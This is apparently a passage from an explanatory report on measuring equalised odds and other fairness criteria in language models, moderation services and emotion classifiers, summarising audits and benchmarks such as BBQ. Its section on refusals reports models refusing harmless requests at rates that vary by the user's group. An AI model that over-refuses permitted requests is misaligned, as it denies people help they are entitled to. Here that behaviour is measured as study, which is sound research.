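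| Model | Accuracy | TPR gap (points) | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.8% | 18 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 32 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7% | 14 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 75.0% | 49 | 41 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 82.4% | 29 | 21 |
| Conventional models, uncorrected | 84.9% | 10 | 9 |

GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o-mini, but its gap in true positive rates was nearly twice as large. DeepSeek-v3.2 had the lowest accuracy and the largest gap, so higher accuracy does not always come with larger gaps. The conventional models had an advantage because they were trained on four-fifths of the census data, while the language models saw no labelled examples.

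### Moderation services

Companies also sell ready-made classifiers for harmful text. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five of these services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. The services included OpenAI's text-moderation-001 and a Google service built on the language model PaLM 2.

The researchers used four labelled datasets. Civil Comments (forum comments that Jigsaw released) and HateXplain contain mostly explicit abuse. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on implied stereotypes, and ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written sentences that express hatred without slurs. Each cell shows the FPR, then the FNR, in per cent.

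| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8 / 8 | 44 / 20 | 13 / 25 | 7 / 52 |
| Google | 58 / 2 | 77 / 4 | 50 / 22 | 39 / 36 |
| Microsoft | 20 / 28 | 61 / 10 | 32 / 42 | 16 / 64 |
| OpenAI | 17 / 26 | 41 / 9 | 9 / 53 | 6 / 54 |
| Perspective | 3 / 21 | 42 / 21 | 22 / 55 | 1 / 75 |

(The paper prints an FNR of 33 per cent for OpenAI on ToxiGen, but its accuracy and FPR imply 54 per cent.)

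Every service missed far more hatred in ToxiGen than in Civil Comments, and wrongly flagged far more harmless posts in HateXplain. Overall, the services tended to over-flag text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and to miss hatred of disabled, Asian and Latino people. Most of the audit's comparisons between groups use pinned AUC, which Jigsaw's researchers had abandoned because it changes with a group's share of toxic comments. This matters less here because Hartmann and colleagues selected equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts about each group.

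Google's service had the highest false positive rates, reaching 99 per cent on ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people and disabled people. It flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless ones.

The way Hartmann and colleagues read Google's output may explain part of this. The service scores texts for topics such as religion, health and finance as well as for insults. The researchers took the highest score among the categories they considered relevant, and their list of categories includes these topics. If they counted the topic scores, a harmless sentence about Judaism could register as hateful because it was about religion. This explanation fits the words that contributed most to Google's false positives, which included "tax", "weapon" and "Hindu".

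The other services' scores also varied with identity terms. When the researchers swapped words in otherwise identical sentences, "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than its majority counterpart. Words for Latino people usually scored lower than their white counterparts, which may help explain why the services missed hatred of Latino people.

Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 of the errors on HateXplain and ToxiGen. Depending on the service, they judged 2 to 13 per cent of the false positives to be hateful and 7 to 12 per cent of the false negatives to be harmless. They were unsure how to classify a further 9 to 18 per cent. Some of the measured errors therefore reflect disputable labels.

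### Anger in African American English

Organisations use programs that detect emotion in text to analyse product reviews, monitor mental health and screen job applicants. These programs act as yes-or-no classifiers for each emotion, so auditors can compare their error rates across dialects.

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) did this with 875 tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014. About half had many features of AAE, which the paper calls African American Vernacular English. Three African American speakers of the dialect labelled these tweets, and annotators from inside and outside the group labelled the rest.

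SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier based on the small language model BERT, wrongly detected anger in 25 per cent of tweets with few features of African American English (AAE) and 60 per cent of those with many. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often, in about 12 per cent of tweets overall, but its false positive rate was 2.8 times as high for AAE tweets. It also missed joy four times as often in AAE tweets. Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on more diverse texts, had slightly smaller disparities, with ratios of 2.6 for false anger and 3.5 for missed joy.

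Swearing may partly explain the false positives for anger. The models' predictions and the outsiders' labels both depended more on features of AAE that involve profanity than the AAE speakers' labels did. Lenient labelling by the AAE speakers does not seem to be the explanation, because they marked anger more often than the outsiders did.

Dorn and colleagues labelled the two sets of tweets differently, which is one weakness of their comparison. Each AAE tweet had only one or two annotators, while the others had more than three on average, so the two sets differ in labelling procedure as well as dialect.

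### Correcting a model with closed weights

Many of the most capable language models are available only as a service. Their users cannot retrain the weights or inspect the model's internal representation of a text, so they cannot use most methods for building fairness into training. They can still use post-processing, which needs only the model's output.

In 2022, Ioana Baldini and colleagues applied post-processing, including Hardt and colleagues' method, to language models they had fine-tuned to detect toxic text, according to *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025). Such post-processing requires data on each person's group, which a lender or employer may not have.

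Xian and colleagues therefore ask the language model to estimate the group as well as the label. Their method relies on a theoretical result that the best classifier under equalised odds requires only the probability of each combination of label and group for a given person.

First, they ask the model whether a person earns more than $50,000 and assign a letter to each answer. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and some services report the highest of these probabilities, so they can read the probability of each letter. They then ask for the person's sex twice, first telling the model to suppose that the income is above $50,000, then that it is below.

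Suppose the model puts the probability of a high income at 0.6, and the probability that the person is a woman at 0.25 if the income is high and 0.5 if it is low. Multiplying gives the four joint probabilities:

| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| More than $50,000 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| $50,000 or less | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Second, they calibrate these estimates, because the model's raw probabilities may depend on how the question is phrased or reflect a different population. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the actual combination of sex and income from the raw probabilities. This requires a set of people whose income and sex are both known.

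Third, they train a small classifier on only the calibrated figures, using an ordinary fairness method such as MinDiff or the reductions approach. If the original model missed too many high-earning women, the small classifier can give more weight to the top-left figure, which in effect lowers the income threshold for people whose records suggest that they are women. Nobody has to state their sex when the classifier is in use, but it still treats people differently based on a guess about their sex.

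Xian and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and three open models. On five data sets, the corrected classifiers generally combined accuracy and fairness better than mixing the uncorrected classifier with one that gives everyone the same answer could.

On the Bias in Bios data, two questions were enough, one about occupation and one about sex, because a biography usually makes the person's sex clear. The most accurate classifier built on the language models violated equalised odds by 49 percentage points. This is the largest gap between men and women for any pair of true and predicted occupations, so it may come from a rare occupation. Asking about sex added little, because a classifier using only the 28 occupation probabilities could identify the person's sex with a balanced accuracy of 88 per cent.

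On Civil Comments, the groups were comments that mention one or more of five religions, and the aim was to equalise the groups' false positive rates. The violation was 0.007, but even a violation this small can reflect large gaps, because the measure multiplies each group's gap by the share of all comments that are harmless and mention that group's religions. If these shares added up to a tenth, an average gap of seven percentage points would give 0.007.

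The method seems most useful when labelled data are scarce. On the census data, with fewer than about 1,000 labelled examples, a classifier using the four probabilities did better than classifiers using the original census features or an open model's internal representations. With more data, it stopped improving and the other two did better. But a few hundred examples are too few to check whether error rates are equal, especially for small groups.

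### Asking the model to be fair

A simpler approach is to tell the model to treat groups equally. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for a good instruction. A language model writes a sentence about fairness, then classifies people with that sentence in its prompt. It receives the resulting selection rates and writes a new sentence, repeating the process for 100 rounds. One example instruction tells the model to give women and men the positive label "with equal probability". The paper lists selection rates of 23 per cent for women and 35 per cent for men with that instruction.

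Unsurprisingly, such an instruction falls short, since a model that classifies one person at a time has no access to its other classifications and so cannot adjust its answers to equalise a rate. Cherepanova and colleagues also tried a method that avoids this problem, which gives the model a batch of its own predictions and has it change borderline ones.

The researchers mainly targeted demographic parity, which can be checked without true labels. Equalised odds is harder to achieve this way, because someone has to supply the true labels before the model or its user can compare error rates. The researchers also selected their best prompts by measuring demographic parity on the test data, which tends to make those prompts look fairer than they will be on new cases.

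### Rewarding fair reasoning

*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) intervenes in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The researchers began with 4,395 questions from BBQ, a benchmark that often invites stereotyped answers. Four versions of Llama, Meta's open language model, generated about 255,000 steps of reasoning in response, and GPT-4o-mini labelled 53,500 of these steps as biased. In a check on 100 steps, its labels agreed with human judgements 75 per cent of the time, while humans agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a small *reward model* to predict GPT-4o-mini's labels.

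For each new case, a language model writes 32 separate lines of reasoning, each ending in an answer. The reward model gives each line a fairness score *r* between 0 and 1, and the answers are combined in a vote with weights proportional to

exp(*r* ÷ τ).

A lower τ gives more weight to the fairest reasoning. In one COMPAS case, a line of reasoning relied on the defendant's record, scored 0.93 and led to the conclusion that the risk was low. Another treated his race as a risk factor, scored 0.70 and led to the conclusion that the risk was high. With τ at 0.2, the first gets about 3.2 times as much weight as the second.

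The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, a very small language model. The reward model reduced the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants on COMPAS by 25 to 75 per cent, with no loss of accuracy. For comments about Christians and Muslims, the equalised odds gap started at more than 60 points and fell by more than ten, so a large gap probably remained. Instructing the model to avoid bias also narrowed some gaps, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

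This method does not use the true labels or error rates, so it can narrow the gaps only if biased reasoning causes them. Gaps caused by different base rates or poor data may remain even if the reasoning is fair. When Hall and colleagues used the method with another model, Mistral-7B, on COMPAS, the TPR gap was larger than with an unweighted vote, although the combined equalised odds measure improved.

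The reward model also cannot distinguish biased remarks that affected the answer from those that did not. In another case, it gave nearly identical scores to reasoning that relied on a racial stereotype and reasoning that mentioned the stereotype but then set it aside.

### Language models against conventional methods

Li and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing or altering the examples in a prompt with eight conventional methods. The table shows some of their results for race on the COMPAS data. Li and colleagues treat *not* reoffending as the positive label, so the TPR gap here corresponds to the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica reported.

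| Method | Accuracy | TPR gap (points) | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional models, uncorrected | 64.6% | 24 | 26 |
| Conventional models, post-processed for equal error rates | 60.5% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 64.3% | 78 | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini, balanced examples | 60.8% | 68 | 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini, some examples given false labels | 43.8% | 25 | 23 |
| GPT-4o-mini, examples chosen by an automated search | 60.4% | 19 | 12 |
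| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on all the training data | 67.5% | 62 | 45 |

A TPR gap of 78 points means that GPT-4o-mini cleared at least 78 per cent of the harmless defendants in one racial group and at most 22 per cent of those in the other. The model's overall accuracy was almost the same as that of the uncorrected conventional models, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the gap.

Balanced examples helped much less here than *DecodingTrust* suggests. On the same data, they narrowed the gap between men and women from 15 points to 3, so the effect depends on which groups are compared. Giving some examples false labels narrowed the racial gap but made the model less accurate than random guessing. The automated search did better, but with its examples the model's balanced accuracy was only 57 per cent, when random guessing would score 50 per cent. Some of the improvement in fairness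 probably came from the model giving most people the same answer.

Across three data sets, the conventional methods were significantly fairer in 13 of 18 comparisons. This is good evidence against relying on examples in the prompt, but weaker evidence against language models themselves, because several of the conventional methods act directly on the predictions or the training data, and the prompt-based methods do neither. When the researchers adjusted the COMPAS data to weaken the link between race and outcome before fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on them, the model's TPR gap fell from 62 points to 5. They did not try post-processing the language model's predictions, which Baldini and colleagues had done.

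### Prompts, thresholds and test sets

An audit's result applies to a particular way of using the model. Dorn and colleagues tried six wordings of their instructions and found that five gave similar overall F1 scores, while the sixth scored clearly lower. They do not report how the wording affected the gaps between dialects, which could change even if F1 does not.

Error rates can depend more on the threshold than on the model. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75 per cent of the hateful sentences but had an AUC of 83 per cent, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of them but also produced more false positives.

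Audits that use the same texts may also define the labels differently. For their overall results on Civil Comments, Hartmann and colleagues kept only comments on which all annotators agreed, which leaves out the hardest cases. Xian and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if any annotator marked it toxic. The two studies' false positive rates are therefore not directly comparable.

The composition of the test set matters too, but not in quite the way that Li and colleagues suggest. They argue that earlier studies made language models look fairer by testing them on samples with equal numbers from each combination of group and label. Their own figures for GPT-4o-mini on the census data, without examples in the prompt, allow a check:

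| Test set | Selection-rate gap, sex | TPR gap, sex | Selection-rate gap, race | TPR gap, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sample of 512 | 14 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Random sample of 512 | 26 | 16 | 19 | 26 |
| Full test set | 26 | 18 | 21 | 16 |

Balancing shrinks the gap in selection rates between men and women because it makes their base rates equal. But the TPR is calculated only from high earners within each group, so changing the number of people in each category should not systematically alter it. The racial TPR gap was smaller on the full test set than on either sample. A random sample of 512 census records contains only about a dozen high earners who are not white, so the 26-point figure is probably inflated by chance.

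Language models may also have seen the test data during training. The census records date from the 1990s, and ProPublica's COMPAS data have been public since 2016. Li and colleagues point out that such leakage would probably favour the language models, which still did worse in their comparison. But it could make any single audit too optimistic, because a model that has memorised some of the answers makes fewer mistakes in every group, and the measured gap may be smaller than the gap on new cases.

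Familiar data can make a model look better than it is, even if the model has not memorised the data. Perspective's AUC was 97 per cent on Civil Comments, which Perspective's developer had published, but between 70 and 83 per cent on the other three collections.

Companies also replace their models faster than researchers can audit them. Every model in the tables above now has a newer successor, whose error rates may differ. Wang and Song's September 2026 test, described in the previous section, covers more recent models, but it measures only whether they recognise hate speech in short, artificial sentences.

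## Can the criterion apply when a model writes text instead of choosing a label?

People mostly use language models to produce text, such as letters, explanations and advice, that has no single correct version. Equalised odds compares people who have the same label (Y), but if a manager asks a chatbot for reference letters for two employees, Maria and Mark, no data set records which letters they deserve. Two good letters can also differ in every sentence, so we cannot simply count how many are right. The protected attribute (A) is unclear too, because it could describe the manager, the employee or the letter's reader.

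### The case against a generally fair model

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that no general-purpose language model can satisfy the usual technical definitions of fairness across all its uses. They write "intractable" more often than "impossible", and they acknowledge that they did not develop the argument mathematically. Some of their points affect equalised odds much more than others do.

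A lender can delete the gender column from a table, but the ordinary text used as training data mentions people's groups everywhere. If a story explains that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, removing her nationality spoils the story. This rules out fairness through unawareness, but equalised odds does not require a model to be unaware of anyone's group, and Hardt and colleagues' own post-processing method uses the group.

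Anthis and colleagues also argue, with explicit reference to equalised odds, that people use language models in too many contexts for a model to be fair in all of them. The same model may screen job applications in one country and help doctors in another, with different groups and different labels. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Lechner and others that no non-trivial model can be fair on every population it might be used on. Correcting a model for one use can also harm another. For example, a model corrected to ignore gender in loan decisions may give worse medical advice, where gender can be essential.

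This is a good argument against certifying a model as fair in general. But a credit score has the same limitation, because equalised odds always describes a classifier's behaviour on a particular population. An employer can still test how a language model screens its own applicants. The employer can also correct the outputs for that use, as Xian and colleagues did, without changing the model for anyone else.

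Anthis and colleagues also point out that combining fair models may produce an unfair system. Suppose two models screen job applications in turn, and each would pass half of the qualified applicants in each group. If they pass the same blue applicants, half of the qualified blue applicants get through both rounds. If their decisions about green applicants are unrelated, only a quarter of the qualified green applicants do. Each model gives the groups equal true positive rates, but the combination does not. An auditor can detect this by testing the final decision, but has to repeat the test whenever someone replaces either model.

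Anthis and colleagues propose that companies share data on how people use their models, and that researchers design tests for particular uses together with the people affected. AI systems could help run such tests on a large scale, though they might bring their own blind spots to the tests. Anthis and colleagues also concede that new definitions of fairness made for general-purpose models might avoid their objections.

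### Four substitutes

Researchers have found several ways to compare groups when a model writes text. Two of them restore a label, and the others don't use one.

| Test | Label (Y) | Group (A) | Prediction (Ŷ) | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with known answers | The person the passage identifies, or "unknown" | The groups of the people in the passage | The answer the model picks | Equalised odds |
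| Refusals | Whether the request is harmful | The group in the prompt or picture | Refuse or comply | Equalised odds |
| Equalised generative treatment | None; real texts about each group are the standard | The group the text is about | All the texts the model generates | Equal accuracy |
| Guessing the user's group | None | The user's group, as a name suggests it | The words of the reply | Demographic parity |

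### Questions with known answers

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses multiple-choice questions about short passages. In one passage, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the model has to say who is bad at maths. The right answer is "unknown". A longer version adds that one child found the class too easy and the other was afraid of failing, so the question has a definite answer. That answer fits the stereotype in half of the longer passages and contradicts it in the other half. The benchmark has 58,492 questions and covers nine kinds of social group.

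With the longer passages, we can calculate ordinary error rates. Suppose a model gives these answers to 200 questions about who is bad at maths:

| Right answer | Model answers "the girl" | Model answers "the boy" | Model answers "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl | 95 | 2 | 3 |
| The boy | 10 | 85 | 5 |

If "bad at maths" is the positive label, the true positive rate is 95 per cent for girls and 85 per cent for boys. The false positive rate is 10 per cent for girls and 2 per cent for boys. The model violates equalised odds on both rates, and both gaps match the stereotype that girls are bad at maths.

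Parrish and colleagues summarise such results in a bias score:

- bias score = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype ÷ answers other than "unknown") − 1

Here the score is 2 × 105/192 − 1, or about 0.09. A model that is always right scores 0, and one that always follows the stereotype scores 1. For the short passages, Parrish and colleagues multiply the result by the share of wrong answers, so a model that rarely guesses gets a low score. They warn that a score near zero does not prove a model unbiased. The score is an average over a small number of templates, and opposite biases in different templates can cancel out.

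The models of 2021 guessed often, and on the short passages up to 77 per cent of a model's errors fitted the stereotype. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested six newer models on questions that combine race with gender or with economic status. On the short race and gender passages, five of the six answered "unknown" at least about 99 per cent of the time, which leaves very few errors to compare.

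All six models still showed a gap on the longer passages about race and economic status. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 80 per cent of the time when the answer fitted a stereotype and 67 per cent when it contradicted one. For Gemma 3, the figures were 76 and 58 per cent. Boufaied and colleagues report the opposite pattern for race and gender in five models. However, their accuracy figures for answers that contradict a stereotype are identical to their bias scores for all six models, which looks like a copying error.

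BBQ provides a correct label to test against by having the model choose among three answers instead of writing text. A model that does well on this task may still write a worse letter for Maria than for Mark.

### Refusing harmless requests

Whether a model refuses can serve as its predicted label for almost any kind of request. If a refusal counts as a prediction of "harmful", the positive label, then the model's false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it refuses, and its true positive rate is the share of harmful requests it refuses.

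*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) explains why evaluators need each request labelled as harmful or harmless. Some groups appear more often in the harmful part of a test set and others in the harmless part. A model that satisfies equalised odds can therefore refuse a much larger share of requests about one group than about another, so overall refusal rates are misleading.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how often models falsely refused prompts that included a persona from one of 15 social groups. The average rate across models was 14.68 per cent. With a Black persona, the rate was zero for some models and 40 per cent for others. With a white persona, it was 41 per cent for Llama models and 6 per cent for Gemma 2.

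*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) covers the other half of the criterion, refusals of harmful requests aimed at particular groups. All the models it tested refused most often when the targets were Jews or Muslims and least often when the targets were Taoists. Here a low refusal rate is bad for the group because the model produces the abuse more often. Testing equalised odds would require refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests, measured on the same models and groups.

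Sometimes it is unclear whether a refusal is a mistake. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about pictures of people. Four hardly ever refused. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65 per cent of the time for Asian people and 49 per cent for Middle Eastern people, while Qwen2-VL refused 51 per cent of the time for Asian people and 35 per cent for Black people. Most of Qwen2-VL's refusals explained that one should not judge people by their appearance. Asian people therefore got the worst service from Qwen2-VL if the questions were harmless, but the best protection if the questions did invite such judgements, because refusing was then correct.

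Refusal rates also don't measure the quality of the replies a model does give. A model could answer everyone's harmless questions and still give one group worse advice.

### Equal quality for each group

In *Equalized Generative Treatment*, Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026) compare output quality across groups directly. They object that earlier criteria for generative models measure only how often each group appears in the output. They call one of these criteria "equalized generative odds", but it requires only equal shares of each group, so it is closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds.

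Their own criterion compares a model's texts about each group with real texts about that group. Let P_a be the distribution of real texts about group *a*, and Q_a the distribution of the model's texts about it. An *f-divergence*, D, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. *Equalised generative treatment* requires, for every pair of groups *a* and *b*,

|D(P_a ‖ Q_a) − D(P_b ‖ Q_b)| ≤ δ,

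where δ is the largest difference one will tolerate. Vérine and colleagues prove that a model can generate the right proportion of each group and still violate this badly. In a simple example with two equally large groups and an overall divergence of 1, the divergence can be 0.02 for one group and 1.98 for the other.

Vérine and colleagues tested language models on Wikipedia biographies, about three-quarters of which were of men. Here, precision is roughly the share of generated texts that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real texts that the model's output covers. Even when the researchers kept the proportion of men and women the same as in the real data, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 had gaps between the sexes of 25 points in precision and 15 in recall. They then fine-tuned the model, concentrating at each step on the group it currently fitted worse, but this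 reduced the gaps only to 22 and 13 points.

Equalising quality can also make a model worse for the group it served better. With a model that generates pictures of faces, the same kind of training almost eliminated the gaps, but recall for the better-served sex fell from 91.7 to 86.6 per cent. Vérine and colleagues prove that, apart from the tolerance δ, a model that meets the criterion cannot fit the data as a whole better than the best available model fits the hardest group. Equalised odds put a similar limit on the lender in Hardt and colleagues' credit-score study.

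The criterion gives each group one figure for quality, so it most closely resembles equal accuracy, which can hide errors in opposite directions. Before the extra training, the face model's precision was 2.0 points higher for one sex, and its recall was 4.2 points higher for the other. When Vérine and colleagues added the two measures together, the difference between the sexes was only 2.2 points. The criterion also treats the real texts as the standard. If real biographies of women dwell on marriage more than those of men do, a model has to do the same to get a perfect score.

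### Guessing who asked

Other audits look only for differences between replies. Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, sent six language models emails from invented library users whose names suggested their sex and race. They trained classifiers to guess the user's group from the reply. If the replies do not depend on the group, the guesses should be right no more often than chance. With six racial groups, chance is 16.7 per cent, and the only statistically significant result was 18.6 per cent, for Llama 3.1.

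Wang, Bradley and colleagues describe this as a test of demographic parity. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) also compares replies without a label, but it checks whether the claims in them differ more between groups than within groups.

Wang, Clark and Peña (2026) found one clear difference in a follow-up with three open models, *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*. When answering questions for a university library, Llama 3.1 used "Dear" and the person's name for 66 per cent of women and 48 per cent of men.

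Parity is more informative here than in lending because the researchers assigned the queries to names at random, so a systematic difference between the replies cannot come from what the groups asked. But the follow-up's classifiers used only the 50 most frequent content words, and Wang, Clark and Peña acknowledge that replies with the same vocabulary can differ in accuracy and helpfulness. One of their queries asked for a city's population in 1963 and 1993. That question has a right answer, so an auditor could compare how often each group received a wrong figure.

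The six models in the original study also changed their tone depending on whether the user was, for example, a student or a professor. Wang, Bradley and colleagues consider this good professional practice. The classifiers detect these differences just as they detect bias, so someone has to decide which differences are acceptable.

### When different answers are correct

Some questions require a model to treat groups differently. An American shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat ignoring such differences as the ideal.

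They built eight sets of 2,000 questions. Half of the questions in each set call for a distinction between two groups, and half call for equal treatment. They use two measures:

- DiffAware = distinctions the model gets right ÷ all questions that call for one
- CtxtAware = distinctions the model gets right ÷ (distinctions it gets right + distinctions it draws where it should treat the groups alike)

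DiffAware resembles the TPR, and CtxtAware resembles precision. A model that gets 600 of 1,000 distinctions right, and draws 200 where it should not, has a DiffAware of 0.60 and a CtxtAware of 0.75. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B were almost perfect on older fairness benchmarks but seldom scored above 0.75 on these measures. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered DiffAware. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was.

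Equalised odds allows correct distinctions between groups, because it compares only people with the same true label. Demographic parity, or a test that swaps "he" for "she", would penalise a model for saying that the American military draft applies to men but not women.

Equalised odds can also fail to detect a model that gets this wrong. Suppose a test asks whether the draft applies to each of 100 men and 100 women, and the right answer is "yes" for every man and "no" for every woman. The TPR can then be calculated only for men and the FPR only for women, so neither rate can be compared between the groups. A model that answered "yes" for everyone would be wrong about all the women, but equalised odds would show no gap. DiffAware would expose the mistake because it measures whether the answers are right.

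DiffAware does not show whether a model recognises some groups' claims more reliably than others', because Wang, Phan and colleagues do not report results by group. One could combine the two ideas in a test of equal opportunity, for instance by checking whether a model recognises the need to accommodate a hijab as often as the need to accommodate a turban.

Half the question sets depend on values as well as facts. In one, the question is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit management analysts from particular groups, and the answer labelled correct is "Black Americans". An opponent of affirmative action would reject that label. Wang, Phan and colleagues accept this and advise people to use only the sets that match their own purposes and values.

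Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models may be able to recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. They asked ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether a situation justified treating groups differently before answering. On the four question sets that depend on values, this produced the highest DiffAware in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But a model can also raise its DiffAware by drawing distinctions everywhere, so a high score is not enough. Wang, Phan and colleagues had found that prompts encouraging distinctions could raise DiffAware but lower CtxtAware. Zhang and colleagues also found that correctly telling a model whether different treatment was justified did not always improve its final decision, so the shortcut is probably only part of the explanation.
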